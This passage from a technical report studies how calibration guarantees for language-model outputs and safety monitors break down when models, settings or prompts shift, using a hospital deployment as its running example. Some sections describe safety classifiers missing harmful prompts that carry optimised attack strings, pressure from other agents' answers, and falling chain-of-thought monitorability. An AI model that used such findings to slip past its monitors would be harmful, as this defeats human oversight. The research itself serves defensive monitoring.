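| Option | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
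|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B (right) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

At a temperature of 1, the set contains A and B, which includes the right answer. At 0.5, B's probability falls below 0.25 and the set contains only A. The options keep the same order at every temperature, so a test of ranking within the question would show no change.

A lower temperature can also raise coverage, because it makes the right answer more probable when f already favours it. Whether coverage rises or falls should then depend on f's accuracy. If f gets fewer than 90% of the questions right, reaching 90% coverage requires including some right answers that f ranked below another option, and cooling tends to push these out of the prediction set. If f gets more than 90% right, the threshold falls among answers that f already ranked first, so cooling should raise coverage.

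Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory that predicts the direction, but their results fit this explanation. In 6 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the matched sets contained fewer than one option on average, so some were empty. At 90% coverage, this implies a very accurate model. Average coverage with mismatched calibration was above 0.90 in five of these six combinations and below 0.90 in all the other 26.

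The MMLU-Pro figures are also a severe case, because 0.5 was the lowest temperature in the study. In nine of the 11 mismatched configurations, the model had been calibrated at a higher temperature. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four temperatures at 4 bits, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.842, and on CommonsenseQA only one of the eight models fell below the target. Coverage on DBpedia-14 varied much more between models, with averages from 0.567 to 0.922. A hospital therefore can't assume that a setting that was harmless for one model will be harmless for its successor.

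The paper concludes that a change in either temperature or precision is enough to cause the problem. Its averages support this for temperature but are weaker evidence for precision. To study precision, the team ran the model at a fixed temperature and averaged over the three precisions, but the mismatched calibration data, as the paper defines them, still included other temperatures. Coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.648 in this comparison, almost the same as before, and temperature alone could account for most of the loss.

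### Taking the largest threshold

If the team doesn't know which configuration will be in use, it can calibrate a separate threshold for each one and use the largest. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this restores coverage for every configuration included in the calibration. Whichever of them is running, its own threshold would give at least 90% coverage. The largest threshold keeps every option that threshold would keep, and possibly more, so the sets contain the right answer at least as often.

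The proof requires labelled calibration data from every configuration. As after a model change, collecting these labels takes little work when the right answers don't depend on f, but a lot when radiologists have to grade each report. The proof also doesn't cover a configuration that is not on the list, such as a new f.

In the MMLU-Pro case, the largest threshold raised average coverage to 0.92. The sets contained 7.5 options on average, compared with 4.0 under mismatched calibration and 7.1 under matched calibration. Most of the increase in set size was therefore unavoidable for models this weak at a 90% target.

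The sets can be much larger than necessary at other temperatures. Suppose that, in the example above, calibration at a temperature of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.85, so the set keeps options with a probability of at least 0.15. At 0.5 the set is again correctly A and B. But at a temperature of 2 the probabilities are closer together, and the same threshold keeps all three options. A team that calibrates for the lowest temperature therefore gets uninformative sets whenever the model runs at a high one.

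Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried pooling the calibration data from all 12 configurations, but coverage on MMLU-Pro was only 0.686. Pooling guarantees 90% coverage on average over the same mix of configurations, but the model was running in just one of them. They also tried guessing the configuration from the model's probabilities and using the largest threshold among the plausible ones. This method has to allow for wrong guesses, so its sets were even larger than those from using the largest threshold overall. For Gemma 2 2B on DBpedia-14, the average set contained 3.5 of the 14 categories with matched calibration, 6.0 with the largest threshold and 10.8 with the guessing method.

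If the vendor reports its settings, none of this is necessary, because the hospital can recalibrate for the configuration in use. The hospital may want to ask the vendor to announce changes in temperature and precision as well as new versions.

### When the model sees other models' answers

Other text in the prompt alongside the question can also change f's scores. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions that each model answered alone. They then asked the questions again after a made-up conversation containing six answers from other "agents". The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

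| What the model saw | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Agents who all gave the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.3% |
| Agents who gave mixed answers | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| Agents who all gave the right answer | 94.1% | 99.8% |

In one run, unanimous wrong answers removed the right answer from the set on 19.8% of the questions and added it on 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points in coverage. With six models and seven types of task, coverage fell further, to 69.8%.

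Hu and Su used one threshold for all four models, which hid large differences between them. With this threshold, Llama-3.1-8B's coverage under pressure was 99.3%, so the model seemed unaffected. But the threshold was too lenient for Llama because the other models often gave the right answer a probability near zero. When Hu and Su calibrated each model separately, coverage under pressure was about 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral-7B and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, while Gemma-2-9B's stayed at 90%. A hospital that runs several models should therefore check coverage for each one.

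A model's confidence when it answered alone was a poor predictor of its coverage under pressure. Qwen2.5-32B was the most confident model in the study, but its coverage fell to 63%. The rate at which a model abandoned a right answer to agree with the others was a better predictor. Across six models, this rate's rank correlation with coverage under pressure was −0.89 in one set of experiments and −0.71 in another. A vendor could measure this rate before release, though six models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

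Weighting the calibration questions doesn't help here, for the same reason it doesn't help after a model change. Treating the conversation as part of the input doesn't solve the problem, because computing the weights would then require knowing how often each kind of conversation will occur, which an attacker who writes the messages can change at will.

Recalibrating on answers given under pressure restored coverage to 90.0%. The average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, so coverage rose mostly because the method ruled out fewer wrong answers. Recalibrating this way also requires the team to anticipate the pressure. That is realistic if f always reads drafts from the same other models, but not if someone tampers with the messages.

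### Filtering the claims in an answer

Prediction sets suit questions with a short list of options, but a report or biography has no such list. Mohri and Hashimoto's 2024 method, conformal factuality, instead removes doubtful claims from the answer. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and a scorer rates how well the evidence supports each one. The method deletes every claim whose score is at or below a calibrated cut-off. It guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 90%, that all the remaining claims in an answer are true.

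For example, suppose an answer has five claims that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the claims at 0.6 and 0.3 are false. If only claims that score above the cut-off are kept, the lowest cut-off that removes both false claims is 0.6, which leaves two true claims. With 50 calibration answers and a target of 90%, the method finds this lowest cut-off for each answer, sorts the 50 values and uses the 46th smallest.

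Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this guarantee in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* on answers that a model wrote with the relevant reference text in its prompt. They used FActScore (requests for short biographies), MATH-1K (competition mathematics problems) and NQ-1K (questions that people typed into a search engine). In the main test, Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, and the team calibrated the filter either on 50 of that model's answers or on human-annotated claims that GPT-4 had written for the original study.

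With GPT-4's claims as calibration data, the share of filtered answers without a false claim often fell below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was large on MATH-1K. Some scorers, which were small models trained to judge whether one text supports another, kept the share near the target, but the filter then deleted many more true claims.

Even this partial success depended on the model used. When Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen3-4B with Llama-3.2-3B or the much smaller SmolLM2-360M, the scorers that had seemed robust behaved differently. The replacement both wrote the answers and served as the language-model scorer, so the experiment doesn't show which role mattered. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that a scorer that remained robust after one change of model would remain so after the next.

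This is the closest of the four studies to a real model change, since the calibration data came from one model and the new answers from another. But the labeller changed too. People had labelled GPT-4's claims, while a language model, gpt-5-nano, labelled the new ones, and a stricter or more lenient labeller would also change the result. The calibration sets were also small. With 50 exchangeable answers and a 90% target, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across calibration sets, so chance could explain a small shortfall but not a large one.

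In a second experiment, the team changed only the mistakes, replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the new answers with false ones that gpt-5-nano had written to sound plausible. The share of fully true answers fell sharply as the number of false claims rose. This resembles the earlier case of an updated f whose remaining mistakes are fluent, except that here the mistakes also became more common.

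Adding similar false claims to the calibration data brought the share of answers counted as true back up to the target, but only if the team added enough of them. With 25% false claims in the new answers and 10% in the calibration data, the share stayed far below target. Raising the calibration figure to 25% met the target but left many more answers completely empty. An empty answer counts as true because it contains no false claim, so the guarantee can hold while the output is useless. A hospital that monitors this guarantee also needs to track how much text the filter leaves.

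### Reweighting when the subject changes

When the prompts change and f stays the same, reweighting is more likely to work. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated on one subject of the MMLU exam and tested on another. They used 16 open models and 17 subjects, which gives 272 ordered pairs of subjects. Each question had six options.

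With ordinary calibration and a 90% target, every model had some pairs of subjects with coverage well below 90%. For several models, more than half of the pairs fell short. The team's method corrects for the change of subject without any labels from the new one:

1. Convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers with a small language model, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
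2. Estimate a weight for each old prompt with a classifier that tells old prompts from new ones.
3. Choose the threshold from the weighted calibration scores, after adding one imaginary score that lies above any threshold and has the largest weight of any calibration prompt.

The imaginary score replaces the new prompt's own weight, which exact weighting would use. When subjects differ, that weight can be so large that the set has to contain every option. Replacing it gives one threshold for the whole subject and usually smaller sets.

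In the earlier example with 100 calibration scans, the imaginary score makes the method more cautious by raising its effective target from 90% to about 95% of the weighted calibration data. Ninety scans had a weight of 0.5 and ten had a weight of 5.5, for a total of 100. The imaginary score adds another 5.5, and 90% of 105.5 is 94.95, so the threshold has to cover 94.95 of the 100 units of real weight. If the largest weight were more than a tenth of the total including the imaginary score, no finite threshold would be enough, and every set would contain all the options.

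Median coverage over subject pairs rose for all 16 models, and far fewer pairs fell well short of the 90% target. Coverage rose most for the pairs where ordinary calibration had fallen furthest short, and changed little for pairs that already met the target. The prediction sets grew modestly. Results were similar with other prompt representations and other classifiers.

The improvement probably has two causes, which the experiment doesn't fully separate. Weighting gives the most relevant calibration questions more influence, and the imaginary score makes the threshold more cautious when the weights are uneven, as they are likely to be when the subjects differ most. The extra caution does matter, since Lin and colleagues report that coverage could fall short for very different subjects when they shrank the imaginary score's weight. Comparing the method with ordinary calibration at a higher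 coverage target would show how much the weighting itself contributes.

The method does not fully restore the guarantee. As in Barber and colleagues' bound, the proven coverage is 90% minus a term that the team can't measure without labels. The method also needs a batch of new prompts in advance, and the experiments tested only changes of subject in multiple-choice questions. It can't fix the failures that Doula and Mühlhäuser or Hu and Su describe, because the questions in those studies did not change.

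### From coverage to false discoveries

None of these studies measured the FDR, and it can't be calculated from their coverage figures. Coverage falls when right answers get low probabilities, whereas κ, the factor that limits the FDR under stale calibration, depends on how often mistakes get high scores. On MMLU-Pro, mismatched calibration raised the share of all questions whose right answer was missed from 10% to 36%, but this doesn't imply that κ would be 3.6.

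The same shift can still damage both guarantees. In the earlier example, lowering the temperature reduced the right answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.20 and raised wrong option A's from 0.60 to 0.78. If g were the probability f gives its top option, and the hospital trusted any answer with g above 0.75, it would now trust a wrong answer it had previously withheld.

Suppose g works this way on yes-or-no questions, and calibration at a temperature of 1 set the cut-off at 0.75. At a temperature of 0.5, an answer that used to score 0.63 scores 0.75. The hospital therefore trusts every answer that would have scored at least 0.63 before, as if it had lowered its cut-off. Suppose also that, at a temperature of 1, 400 answers scored above 0.75 with 10% errors, and another 200 scored between 0.63 and 0.75 with 20% errors. The share of errors among trusted answers then rises from 10% to about 13%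 (80 in 600).

Raising the temperature to 2 has the opposite effect. Only answers that used to score at least 0.90 now reach 0.75, so the hospital trusts fewer answers. The share of errors among them should fall if higher scores still mean fewer mistakes. Lowering the temperature can therefore break the FDR guarantee, while raising it can only reduce power if that condition holds.

The effect of changing the settings also depends on g's inputs. Gui and colleagues' predictor compares repeated answers to the same input, and these become more alike at a low temperature whether or not they are right. The settings affect a judge only if they change the text it scores.

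The largest-threshold remedy can be adapted to selection. For each new output, the hospital could compute a p-value from each configuration's calibration data and keep the largest. In large samples, this p-value estimates the highest rate at which mistakes reach that output's score under any listed configuration, so by the condition derived earlier the FDR should stay at or below its target. The drawback is that the hospital would trust fewer reports, whereas the original remedy makes prediction sets larger.

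Hu and Su's other experiment is closer to selection. They tested a rule from earlier work under which a system acts on an answer if the prediction set contains only that answer, and otherwise refers the question to a person. They applied the rule to the average of the four models' probabilities. Among questions where the other agents' messages had changed the top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer about 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B alone, the figure was 71%. These are percentages of the questions whose top answer became wrong, not of the answers the system acted on, so they are not false discovery rates. But they show that stale calibration can make a system act on a wrong answer that should have gone to a person.

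The rule acted on 44.6% of the questions when the models answered alone, 9.2% under pressure with the old calibration, and 3.6% after recalibration under pressure. Most of the lost autonomy therefore came from the pressure itself, but recalibration cut the remaining share by more than half.

Conformal Alignment has not yet been tested across successive releases of the same model. Doula and Mühlhäuser's overview of earlier work lists it among the methods that do not address mismatched settings. A direct test would calibrate on one release, select among the next release's outputs and have someone check the selected ones. Researchers could also run both releases on the same labelled prompts and compare how often their mistakes reach each score, which would give the first measured values of κ for real updates.

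## Detecting a shift in use and recalibrating

Stale calibration is most dangerous when nobody knows it is stale, for example because a vendor changed f's settings without announcing it. A hospital can monitor f's outputs for signs of a shift and pay experts to label some of those outputs. Monitoring costs little, but it can't show by itself whether more of the trusted reports are now wrong.

### What unlabelled outputs reveal

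Without labels, the hospital can compare new scans, activations and scores with old ones. In the earlier invented example, it would notice that fewer reports scored 0.8 after the update. But it can't observe how often reports with a given score are aligned.

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) describe a case where only the relation between inputs and true labels changes. The inputs are distributed as before and the model gives the same answers, but a fixed share of the true labels, chosen at random, has changed. If that share is 20%, a model that was always right is now right 80% of the time. Comparing inputs or scores can't reveal the drop, because both look the same as before. A hospital would have this problem if its radiologists began to apply a stricter standard to the same reports.

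Other changes are visible, but only in the right quantity. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied language models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news article. They built streams of 200 familiar items followed by 200 items from a changed source, with 50 streams per source, and tried several detectors. Two of those in the table use CUSUM, which adds up small deviations from the usual average and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The third compares how often the model chose each option in the last 50 items with the usual frequencies. These are the shares of streams in which each detector noticed the change, for Qwen3-4B:

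| Change | Distance from familiar inputs (CUSUM) | Model's top probability (CUSUM) | Frequency of chosen options |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subject | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Some requests fit none of the options | 98% | 94% | 98% |
| Some topics become much more common | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Options reordered, reworded or extended | 0% | 8% | 64% |
| No change (false alarms) | 5% | 5% | 10% |

When only the mix of topics changes, each article still looks ordinary and the model is as confident as before, so the change shows only in the frequencies. An alarm doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy has fallen. The smaller model in the study, Qwen3-0.6B, was more accurate after this change than on its original mix of tasks, because news topics are easier than the other tasks.

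*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor on four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. Two are the language models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and the other two are much smaller DeBERTa-type models. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five collections, such as rephrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. The monitor measured the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores and a fixed sample of early scores.

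All 800 streams eventually set off an alarm. In 694 of them, the alarm came only after the change, and a matching harmless stream set off none. The average delay with the shorter window was about 40 prompts. But the new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones harmless, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed. As Leong points out, the experiment measures how well the alarm detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

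Two further tests show that the monitor can raise alarms on harmless prompts and miss harmful ones. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including fiction and programming, the monitor's false-alarm rate on one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on similarly mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. In the other test, the new prompts were 22 harmful requests with added token strings that an algorithm had optimised to fool the DeBERTa classifier. These requests mostly scored about as low as harmless prompts, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

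A second classifier can reveal some of these errors without labels. The DeBERTa classifier scored 49 attacked prompts as safe. Comparing its scores with Llama Guard's flagged 37 of them, and comparing its scores with those of another DeBERTa-type classifier flagged 46. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Saeed and colleagues cite a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that decision models and language-model judges err on the same items, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its two predictors make independent errors.

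### Betting against exchangeability

A monitor that runs for years needs protection against false alarms. If a hospital ran a separate test every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any shift. A test martingale limits this chance over the whole period, however long it is. It works like a bet that the data are not exchangeable:

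1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. For each new output, compute a p-value, which is small if the output's score is unusual compared with the reference scores.
3. Multiply the stake by a factor that is large for small p-values and below 1 for ordinary ones. Leong uses 0.3 × p^(−0.7).
4. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

For instance:

| p-value | Factor | Stake |
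|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 7.54 | 3.67 |
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 5.52 |
| 0.02 | 4.64 | 25.6 |

The fourth output triggers the alarm. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the factor averages 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a fair bet of this kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting stake.

The guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given everything that came before. Comparing every new score with the same fixed reference sample can violate this requirement. If the reference scores happen to be slightly too low, many later p-values are slightly too small, and the same error builds up in the stake. In one of Leong's simulations with a related betting test, the false-alarm rate over 500 prompts was at most 0.8% when the test used the true average score and up to 4.5% when it estimated that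 average from 500 scores.

A long quiet period also makes the test slow, because under this rule the stake typically shrinks by about 40% after each ordinary output. Leong therefore started a new bet at every prompt, kept the latest 50 running and raised the alarm level to 1,000. This version had false-alarm rates of at most 1%, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor, though the harmless test streams were drawn from the reference scores. But when 30% of the prompts came from a shifted collection, it detected the change in only 57% of Llama Guard's streams and 77% of ShieldGemma's, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor detected it in all of them.

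*WATCH* (2025), by Prinster and colleagues, builds its martingales from weighted conformal p-values. According to Leong, this lets the method adapt to covariate shift while it looks for the point where the data changed.

The changes a martingale can detect depend on how its p-values are computed. If the hospital computes them from g's scores alone, the martingale cannot detect that radiologists have adopted a stricter standard. If a radiologist grades a few random reports each week, the hospital can instead compute each p-value from the gap between g's score and the radiologist's verdict, which makes the test sensitive to changes in how scores relate to verdicts.

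### Moving the threshold after each error

Where labels keep arriving, the hospital can skip detection and adjust the threshold continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for prediction sets. Their method keeps a working error level α_t, which can differ from the target α, and builds each set as if α_t were the target. A lower α_t gives larger sets. Once the true answer is known, the update is

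α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and the paper's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005:

| Output | Working level | Did the set contain the answer? | Next working level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | No | 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | Yes | 0.0960 |
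| 3 | 0.0960 | Yes | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | No | 0.0920 |

Nine successes cancel one miss, so the level stays in place only if the sets miss 10% of the time. The level also can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every possible answer and can't miss, which pushes the level back up. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses. Since the total movement is limited, the misses must average out to the target. After T outputs, the observed share of misses differs from α by at most

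(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This holds for any sequence of data, including one in which the vendor replaces f halfway through. But with the values above, the bound is 181/T, which allows a difference of 18 percentage points after 1,000 outputs and 1.8 points after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 would reduce the bound to 1.9 points after 1,000 outputs, but three misses in a row would then push the level from 0.1 to below 0, and the next set would contain everything.

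Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show four in detail, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. For these four, the adaptive method kept coverage over two-year windows within the range that chance would explain. Stock prices provide a new label automatically every day, whereas a radiologist has to label each X-ray.

The method also reacts slowly to a sudden change. Suppose that after an update the sets miss 20% of answers at a working level of 0.1, and that the level would have to fall to 0.02 to bring the miss rate back to 10%. If the miss rate falls linearly with the level, a method with a step size of 0.005 needs about 110 labelled outputs on average to bring it down to 15%. A hospital that knows the date of the update could instead use those 110 labels to calibrate from scratch.

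Kotte's results showed that adjusting the threshold can also miss the target badly if the hospital receives verdicts only on the reports it trusts. Grading a random sample of all reports avoids this, but the long-run guarantee then applies only to the sample and is still about coverage rather than the FDR.

### After an alarm, before any labels arrive

Between an alarm and the first new labels, the hospital can make its threshold stricter or reweight its old calibration data. Neither is dependable.

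Saeed and colleagues' alignment predictor is a logistic regression that estimates from the model's uncertainty whether its choice is wrong. They trained it on the original tasks and two additional ones, then set a stricter threshold to keep errors among the answered items below 10%. In 27 tests on shifted data (nine kinds of shift, three training runs each), the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 tests for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 3 for the 4-billion one. When they used the model's top probability instead of the trained predictor, the counts were 15 and 5. The trained predictor therefore transferred fairly well, but it left 62% of the shifted items unanswered for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one.

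Failures were hard to correct after an alarm. On MMLU exam questions, where the models were often confidently wrong, the full system switched to a stricter threshold once its monitor detected the change. This lowered the share of streams with too many errors from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

After each alarm, Leong reweighted the calibration data, using a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones by their activations. With at least 768 activation values per prompt and only a few hundred prompts, this classifier often separated the two groups perfectly. When it did, every old prompt got the smallest weight the method allowed. Equal weights have no effect, so three of the four safety classifiers got almost no correction.

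The effective sample size stayed at the full 300 because the weights were equal, so it could not be used to detect the problem. Compressing the activations to 32 numbers restored unequal weights and raised coverage on public jailbreaks from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. These gains are hard to interpret because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, which is more than a covariate shift, and because Leong did not measure the size of the prediction sets.

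### Using a small labelled sample

Zhou and colleagues start with an old classifier and a small labelled sample from the new population. They train an audit model on half of the sample to estimate the probability that the old classifier's answer is right, and use the other half for calibration. If the old classifier answers "tumour" and the audit model gives that answer a 0.7 probability of being right, the prediction set is based on probabilities of 0.7 for "tumour" and 0.3 for "no tumour". In this report's terms, the audit model is a fresh g, calibrated on fresh data.

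The test used tissue images from Camelyon17, a collection from several hospitals. The old classifier came from one hospital, and 10% of the new images came from another. The labelled samples ranged from 200 to 2,000 images, and the target was 90% coverage.

Fresh calibration brought overall coverage to 90% without any change to the old classifier. But the sets left out the correct answer too often on images that were hard for that classifier. An overall guarantee allows this because if the new hospital supplies 10% of the images, coverage can be 50% on those and 94.4% on the rest, and the total is still 90%. Retraining the classifier on the small sample gave sets that were unnecessarily large and no better matched to the difficulty of the image. The audit model raised coverage on hard images while keeping the sets about as small as before.

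This supports using a few hundred labels for a new g before trying to retrain f. In the experiments, at most 40% of the images were new, so the evidence is limited to cases where most of the data had not changed. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the audit model may be poor with very few labels, and that splitting the sample makes this worse.

Saeed and colleagues' experiments show why retraining needs more labels. They fine-tuned their models on new tasks and kept an update only if it gave a statistically significant improvement on 80 held-out items. The small model's update failed this test with 75 training examples of bank customers' requests but passed with 150 and 300, raising accuracy from 18% to 40% and 47% respectively. The larger model's updates on financial news failed the test in all three runs. Other methods that did adapt to this task ended up 3 to 7 points more accurate on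 it, but 80 items are too few to confirm a gain of that size.

### How many fresh labels recalibration needs

For Conformal Alignment, the smallest possible p-value with n calibration units is 1/(n + 1). To select k of m outputs at a target of α, the procedure needs p-values of at most αk/m, so

n ≥ m/(αk) − 1.

Selecting 100 of 500 reports at α = 0.1 needs p-values of at most 0.02 and therefore at least 49 calibration units. The minimum depends on the share of reports that the hospital wants to trust:

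| Share selected | Minimum labels, α = 0.1 | Minimum labels, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 39 |
| 20% | 49 | 99 |
| 10% | 99 | 199 |
| 2% | 499 | 999 |

These figures are only the minimum needed for selection to be possible. With 49 labels, the top 100 reports pass only if no misaligned calibration report scores as high as the lowest of them. If one does, a shorter list can't pass either, because it would need p-values below 0.02, which 49 labels can't produce. The procedure then selects nothing unless a much longer list passes.

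Suppose g is good enough that only 5% of the top fifth of reports are misaligned, half the permitted share. A random report then has a 1% chance of being misaligned and in the top fifth. The chance that the top 100 pass follows from the binomial distribution:

| Calibration labels | High-scoring mistakes allowed | Chance that the top 100 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | 61% |
| 99 | 1 | 74% |
| 199 | 3 | 86% |
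| 499 | 9 | 97% |

A hospital in this position would want at least 200 labels, and more if g's error rate were closer to the target. The variant that tolerates a change in how often f makes mistakes needs more labels. Its smallest p-value depends on the number of misaligned calibration reports, so it needs 49 such reports. If 20% of reports are misaligned, that takes about 245 labels.

Checking an existing threshold can take fewer labels than setting a new one. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) proves that a fresh, independent labelled sample can certify the coverage of any finished prediction-set method. The calculation is the standard confidence bound for a proportion, so it also works for the share of errors among reports above a fixed threshold. To show with 90% confidence that this share is below 10%, a hospital needs 22 random reports from above the threshold if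 none is wrong and 78 if four are wrong. If 8% are wrong, it needs more than 400. The sample must play no part in choosing the threshold, so if the check fails and the hospital uses the same reports to pick a stricter one, it needs new reports to certify that threshold.

Saeed and colleagues used this kind of bound with a target error rate of 5%, but their system usually could not certify any threshold. It then answered none of the shifted items, which kept the error rate at zero but was useless. After fine-tuning, they set new thresholds for a 10% target with 160 labels per task. On financial news, the small model then answered only about 5 of 400 items and got 2 of them wrong. On its original tasks, it answered 64.5% of items with an error rate of 11.6%, which is slightly above the target but could be due to chance.

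The number of labels needed to correct g's probabilities depends on how they are wrong. If all of them are too high or too low by a similar amount, the hospital mainly needs to know the current share of aligned reports. One hundred labels estimate this share with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, and 400 labels reduce that maximum to 2.5. If the error varies with the score, the hospital needs to correct the whole curve, which takes more labels. With 700 labels, about the number in Xiao and colleagues' test on a new dataset, ten equal score groups would each contain 70, giving a standard error of up to 6 percentage points per group. Fitting a smooth curve reduces this error by combining information from neighbouring groups.

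All of these calculations assume that the labels come from the model and prompts now in use, and that the hospital picks the reports at random. Labels from cases that doctors complained about would overstate the error rate.

### Rechecking at each release

A new model release is the easiest shift to prepare for, because the developer knows about it in advance and can run both versions on the same prompts. A useful published comparison would report the old predictor's misses and false alarms on each version, first at its old threshold and then after recalibration. Results for a retrained predictor on the new version alone can't show whether the old predictor would have failed.

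The studies of systems closest to deployment don't make this comparison. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Leong tested two released safety classifiers, changing the prompts but not the version of any model. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that chain-of-thought monitorability, roughly how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, fell with GPT-6 Astra.

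A new model release can also break the predictor's software. Leong asked several reasoning models, which write out hidden reasoning before they answer, to score prompts for harmfulness. When responses were limited to 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score in 100 attempts each, because the reasoning used up the limit. Software that converts an empty response into a default score would hide this failure.

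For o3, half of the harmless prompts received a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with attack strings needed a limit of 117. A team that switches its judge to a reasoning model and tests it only on harmless prompts could therefore set the limit too low for the prompts that matter most. Counting empty responses would reveal the problem immediately and requires no labels.
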